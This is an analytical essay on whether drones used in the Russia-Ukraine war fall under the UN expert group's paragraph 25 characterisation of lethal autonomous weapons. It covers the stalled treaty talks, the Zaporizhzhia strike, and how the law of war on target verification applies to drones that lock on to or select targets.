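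Under the use reading, a drone falls outside the definition whenever a person picks the specific target, because the exclusion concerns what people determine for a given attack. Czechia took a similar view, arguing that the roles of people and machine in a particular operation matter as well as the technical design. The same drone could therefore meet the definition on one mission but not on the next.

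The use reading seems to fit sub-paragraph (a) better. The opening sentence already leaves out weapons that can't select targets, so the exclusion affects only weapons that can. Supporters of the capability reading could reply that the exclusion is meant only to reassure owners of fire-and-forget missiles. They could also point out that, under the use reading, a state could put a search mode on every drone it owns, promise not to use it, and keep the whole fleet outside the characterisation.

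It makes more sense to judge a drone's capability by the software it has on board, including modes that are switched off but that a crew could turn on. If capability included anything a drone could do after a software update, almost any drone with a camera and a decent computer would fall under the definition.

### The real cases

| Case | Inside paragraph 25? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
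| TFL-1 drone with a target lock | No | Whether it also carries a search mode |
| Saker Scout finding targets for FPV teams | No on the use reading | Whether its autonomous mode is installed |
| Saker Scout attacking by itself | Yes | The maker's word that this happened |
| V2U with a modem | Unclear | Whether an operator chose the targets |
| V2U without a modem | Probably | Whether crews loaded a description or one specific target |
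| Spiderweb drones that lost their signal | Probably not | The SBU's account that people set the targets |
| "Terminator" quadcopters | Yes | The developer's word that the test took place |

The "Terminator" test would be the easiest to classify if someone could confirm it, because drones that attack anything they recognise in an area are aimed at a class of targets rather than a specific group. Spiderweb is close to an attack on a specific group, such as a row of bombers that planners had identified beforehand.

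The choice between the two readings matters most for the V2U. If the HUR is right that it can search for and select targets, every V2U with that software meets the definition under the capability reading, with or without a modem. Applying the use reading would require knowing what the crew loaded before each launch. The capability reading is therefore easier to apply to captured drones, though inspectors would still need access to the software.

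It is uncertain whether TFL-1 falls under the definition because its maker, The Fourth Law, was testing automatic targeting. If the company ships that function in the same module, even switched off, its drones will match the fourth example above.

### A text without legal force

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text "defining" these weapons. In den Bosch had repeatedly called paragraph 25 a "working characterization". Czechia welcomed that term because the group wasn't trying to write a legal definition, but Australia and China spoke of a definition in the debate. Sub-paragraph (c) allows for the wording to be revised later. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text is descriptive and creates no new legal obligations.

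The group's chair then presented the report to the committee preparing the treaty's Review Conference. The United Nations transcript of that meeting records the recommendation that the conference "consider and endorse" all the elements, including paragraph 25. Russia also hoped the conference would do this, but said that existing law already covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria was disappointed that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions, and wanted the conference to start treaty negotiations based on what was left.

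The conference ended on 21 November without such a mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states wanted new law. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand led the campaign to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia's objections were enough to stop them. The United States also opposed binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to both countries.

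Under the compromise, states will "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028. It is unclear whether the conference also endorsed paragraph 25. Endorsement would have given the wording more political weight without making it law.

An army doesn't have to change how it uses a drone just because the drone falls under paragraph 25. A drone that falls outside it is still subject to legal limits because, as Denmark told the group, the law of war applies regardless of what the characterisation covers.

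## Has a threshold been crossed, or are these guided munitions?

Russia has probably crossed a threshold in this war. The best evidence is a July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia, in which a crew seems to have let a drone with no radio link pick its own target at a petrol station. But most of the argument is about ordinary drones with a target lock, which are much closer to guided missiles. Public statements on both sides often don't make clear which kind of drone they are about.

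### What campaigners and the Red Cross say

*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026), by Stop Killer Robots, the main civil-society coalition against these weapons, states that autonomous weapons "are now being deployed to the battlefield, for example in Ukraine". It doesn't specify whether this means target lock or machine selection. For Ukraine, it links to a magazine article, The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). Newser's summary of that article, *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, describes the Bumblebee as one of the most advanced drones covered. A pilot points it at a target, and it still hits the target after losing contact with the pilot. That is a target lock, so at least part of the coalition's evidence concerns drones that paragraph 25 excludes.

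Members of the coalition are no more specific. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty to Restrict* (2026) quotes a programme director at Amnesty International, who said in November 2026 that autonomous weapons are "no longer a hypothetical future threat". In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the GGE on 1 September, Human Rights Watch doesn't mention Ukraine. It asks states to keep a requirement that people can deactivate such weapons, and to ban those that target people.

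The Red Cross makes a weaker claim. On 25 August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they described as machines targeting humans autonomously. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* describes reports of fully autonomous drones on the battlefield as "unconfirmed". *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) quotes Laurent Gisel, head of the Red Cross unit for arms and the conduct of hostilities, as saying on the same day that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield". Gisel's statement is compatible with the joint warning, because a weapon such as Harpy selects its own targets but attacks radars, not people.

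Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) goes further in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writing on 13 November that machines had already killed soldiers in the "Terminator" test and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. He clearly means that the machines selected their targets, since he objects that the Zaporizhzhia operators chose "a target category, not a victim".

### What officials, officers and developers say

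People who argue that no threshold has been crossed usually say that a person still picks the target. Few of them use the term "guided munition" in public. "Jack", a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that "we're not at full independent 'killer robot' level" and described the current state as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. The interviews seem to predate the Zaporizhzhia strike.

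Ukraine's Defence Ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026). The ban doesn't seem to cover trials. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. While still minister, he called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" in an interview relayed by razomua.media.

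Not all soldiers are sceptical that a threshold has been crossed. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, said of the Russian drones there that "machines are making decisions to strike".

Even descriptions of a single drone model conflict. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, calls Ukraine's Hornet drones fully AI-powered and says they struck "without human intervention". Modern Ghana's *Ukraine* calls the Hornet "partially operated by AI" and describes antennas in its wings and a control signal hidden among civilian wifi traffic. A pilot could therefore have chosen the targets.

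### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, for The New York Times, that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to that station and then choose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

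Investigators found cameras but no antennas on the drones, and Meduza reports that none of the group of about six was transmitting. The drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same small computer as the V2U. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see stored terrain images and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise. This is better evidence than anyone has published about the V2U, because the experts say they read the software rather than inferring its purpose from the parts.

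The account still depends on Ukrainian officials. Reporters photographed the modules of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described that drone more modestly as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

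Even if the account is right, the software didn't choose the people who died. They died because the drone failed to clear a building, which could also happen to a drone flying to fixed coordinates. The drone's range of possible targets was also narrow, since people had picked the station. If they had also identified the tanks there beforehand, the drone might fall outside paragraph 25, like the drone sent against a known row of bombers. The drone was apparently looking for tanks of gas, so the Red Cross could consistently speak of being "close" to its red line a day after the story appeared.

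An earlier claim of a first autonomous killing is a reason for caution. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating fighters with drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news outlets took this to mean that a machine had autonomously killed people in 2020. But the panel didn't say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that mode, or explain how it knew which mode the crews had used, and the maker said an operator had to approve each attack. By 2024 Scientific American was calling the Libyan story "rumours".

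### "Weapons have homed in on targets for decades"

Heat-seeking missiles have long steered themselves, and Scientific American notes that, by some definitions, autonomous weapons date back to the pressure-triggered landmines of the American Civil War. On this view, a drone with a target lock is in the same category as the Javelin anti-tank missile.

One reply is that the drones are far cheaper and more numerous. Loitering munitions on sale in 2023 cost about $50,000 each, enough to buy more than a hundred Vyriy-10 drones with terminal guidance. At that scale, even rare errors add up. If one lock in a hundred jumped to the wrong object, an order of 10,000 drones would lead to a hundred mistaken strikes.

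Another reply is that these drones, unlike Harpy, identify targets by appearance. Zak Kallenborn, the CSIS analyst, told Scientific American that a weapon with only a camera is "much, much more prone to error", partly because tiny changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it.

Where a weapon is used matters as well as its sensor. In 2007 the British military hastily redesigned its Brimstone missile for Afghanistan, fearing that it might mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a truckload of insurgents. The risk came from using the missile where civilian and military vehicles mixed, as they do in much of Ukraine.

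The point about recognition is a strong objection to machine selection but a weaker one to a target lock, because a tracker only has to follow what the pilot marked, without identifying it. Price and numbers may be good reasons to regulate target-lock drones, but they don't make them a different kind of weapon. The comparison with other munitions can also favour the drones. Some experts cited by Kramer argue that weapons should be required to have AI in future, since an ordinary shell or unguided bomb can't detect what it will hit. If drones replaced artillery fire on a village, civilians there might be safer.

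### "A person still chose the target"

With a target lock, the pilot makes the main decision before the software takes over, but the scene can change afterwards. Gisel pointed out that a combatant can surrender or be wounded, and so gain protection from attack, and that civilians can enter the area. Lucy Suchman, a sociologist at Lancaster University who studies how people and machines interact, thinks human control means both checking the target by eye and being able to call off the strike. A pilot who locks on to a target has checked it by eye, but can't call off the strike once the drone is jammed.

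Many ordinary weapons also fail the second test. An artillery shell can fly for longer than a TFL-1 drone steers itself, and its crew can't recall it either. The objection, like Ireland's point about stale choices, gets stronger the longer the weapon flies. Homing missiles can also lose track of their targets, so that problem doesn't set these drones apart.

Another concern is that the human may be choosing in name only. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the AI. The concern applies mainly to software that proposes targets, where a pilot who accepts every outlined shape adds little judgment. With a simple tracker, the pilot has to find the target first.

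Human choice does not guarantee restraint. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026) cites Kherson, where Russian pilots have hunted civilians with drones they steered themselves. These attacks were among the worst abuses of the drone war. A UN inquiry drew on more than 300 videos and over 600 Telegram posts, many of which the perpetrators had uploaded.

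### "A software change can turn a tracker into a searcher"

If so, the line between guided and autonomous weapons has arguably already disappeared. Small Wars Journal notes that armies are used to writing rules for equipment, buying it and then maintaining it for years. They have no good procedure for a weapon that gains new abilities through an update a week after delivery.

How easy the change is depends on how well the drone has to search. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent campaigner, told Scientific American that building a system to find and kill a human being is "a graduate-student project". Developers told Euromaidan Press that a reliable version is very hard to build. The software has to interpret the scene, track where the drone has been and turn this into steering commands, and even snow on the ground may confuse it. Both claims can be true because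 Russell's system could be crude, though few commanders would want to use a crude system near their own troops.

Owning a drone that could search for targets is indeed different from sending it to do so, even if the chair of the GGE wanted paragraph 25 to depend on what a system can do. But the reply that capability is not use depends on armies continuing to hold back, and they have strong reasons not to. Pilots are scarce and the enemy hunts them, and machine selection would let one operator attack several targets at once. "Walrus", who develops drones for the National Guard, expected adoption to increase within 18 months. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will replace human targeting completely.

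Russell has proposed physically separating the on-board computer from the firing circuit, so that a remote operator would have to trigger every strike, whatever the software could do. But this would make a jammed drone useless in its last seconds, unless the operator could arm it before losing the link.

### "The law of war applies whatever the label"

This is true, and for many strikes it matters more than the definition. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a protected object.

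Aurel Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, divides the duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that the target about to be hit is the one they assessed. A pilot with a target lock can do all four before the link fails. For example, the pilot watches a truck, judges whether the picture is clear enough, concludes that it is an army truck carrying ammunition, and marks that truck.

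A crew that sends a drone to find army trucks can't complete the legal assessment before launch. They can decide that such trucks are lawful targets, describe them to the software and set how close a match must be, but they can't check the particular truck because nobody has found it yet. In Sari's example, someone can know that rocket launchers are military by nature without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The crew also can't fully assess proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, because that depends on what is around the target.

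Sari concludes that the machine may have to carry out part of the verification, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagrees. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) stresses that users of autonomous weapons can't determine in advance who or what the weapons will strike. As Sari summarises the paper, people must make the legal judgments themselves rather than delegate them to machines. Users must therefore be satisfied, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it could make would be lawful. For this reason, the ICRC wants strict limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use.

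Sari objects that there is no particular target to judge when the weapon is activated. He adds that the Red Cross itself insists on checking targets continually during an attack, which only the machine can do once it is operating on its own. Taken literally, the Red Cross position would make every weapon that selects its own targets unlawful, but Gisel said the Red Cross wants to ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

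Sari's logic seems right, but it doesn't help today's camera drones much. He would let a machine take over a checking task only if the operator can anticipate how it will perform and account for the result afterwards. The missed targets in Ukraine's battlefield tests suggest that operators can't yet do so. He also lists three ways to comply after launch:

- **Hand control back to a person.** A jammed drone can't do this.
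- **Let the machine make the legal judgment.** Sari notes that proportionality is widely thought to be beyond current systems.
- **Break off when civilians or civilian property might be at risk.** This is the most practical, but the drone must be able to recognise them.

A camera drone searching a town for trucks would therefore probably fail on either view. The two views differ more over an emptier stretch of front. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* suggests that commanders there should take responsibility for choosing the program and the area. It also suggests allowing more autonomy only for certified systems, in zones that commanders have classified by risk and limited in time.

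Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that existing law applies but doubts that anyone could enforce it. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks courts are unlikely to convict a commander whose drone unforeseeably kills someone after losing its link. His Zaporizhzhia example fits this argument less well than the "Terminator" test does, because people chose the petrol station. Unless the station was a military objective, that choice was already unlawful, whatever the software did next. In the "Terminator" test, a prosecutor would have little to examine except the crew's instructions and whatever was left on the ground.
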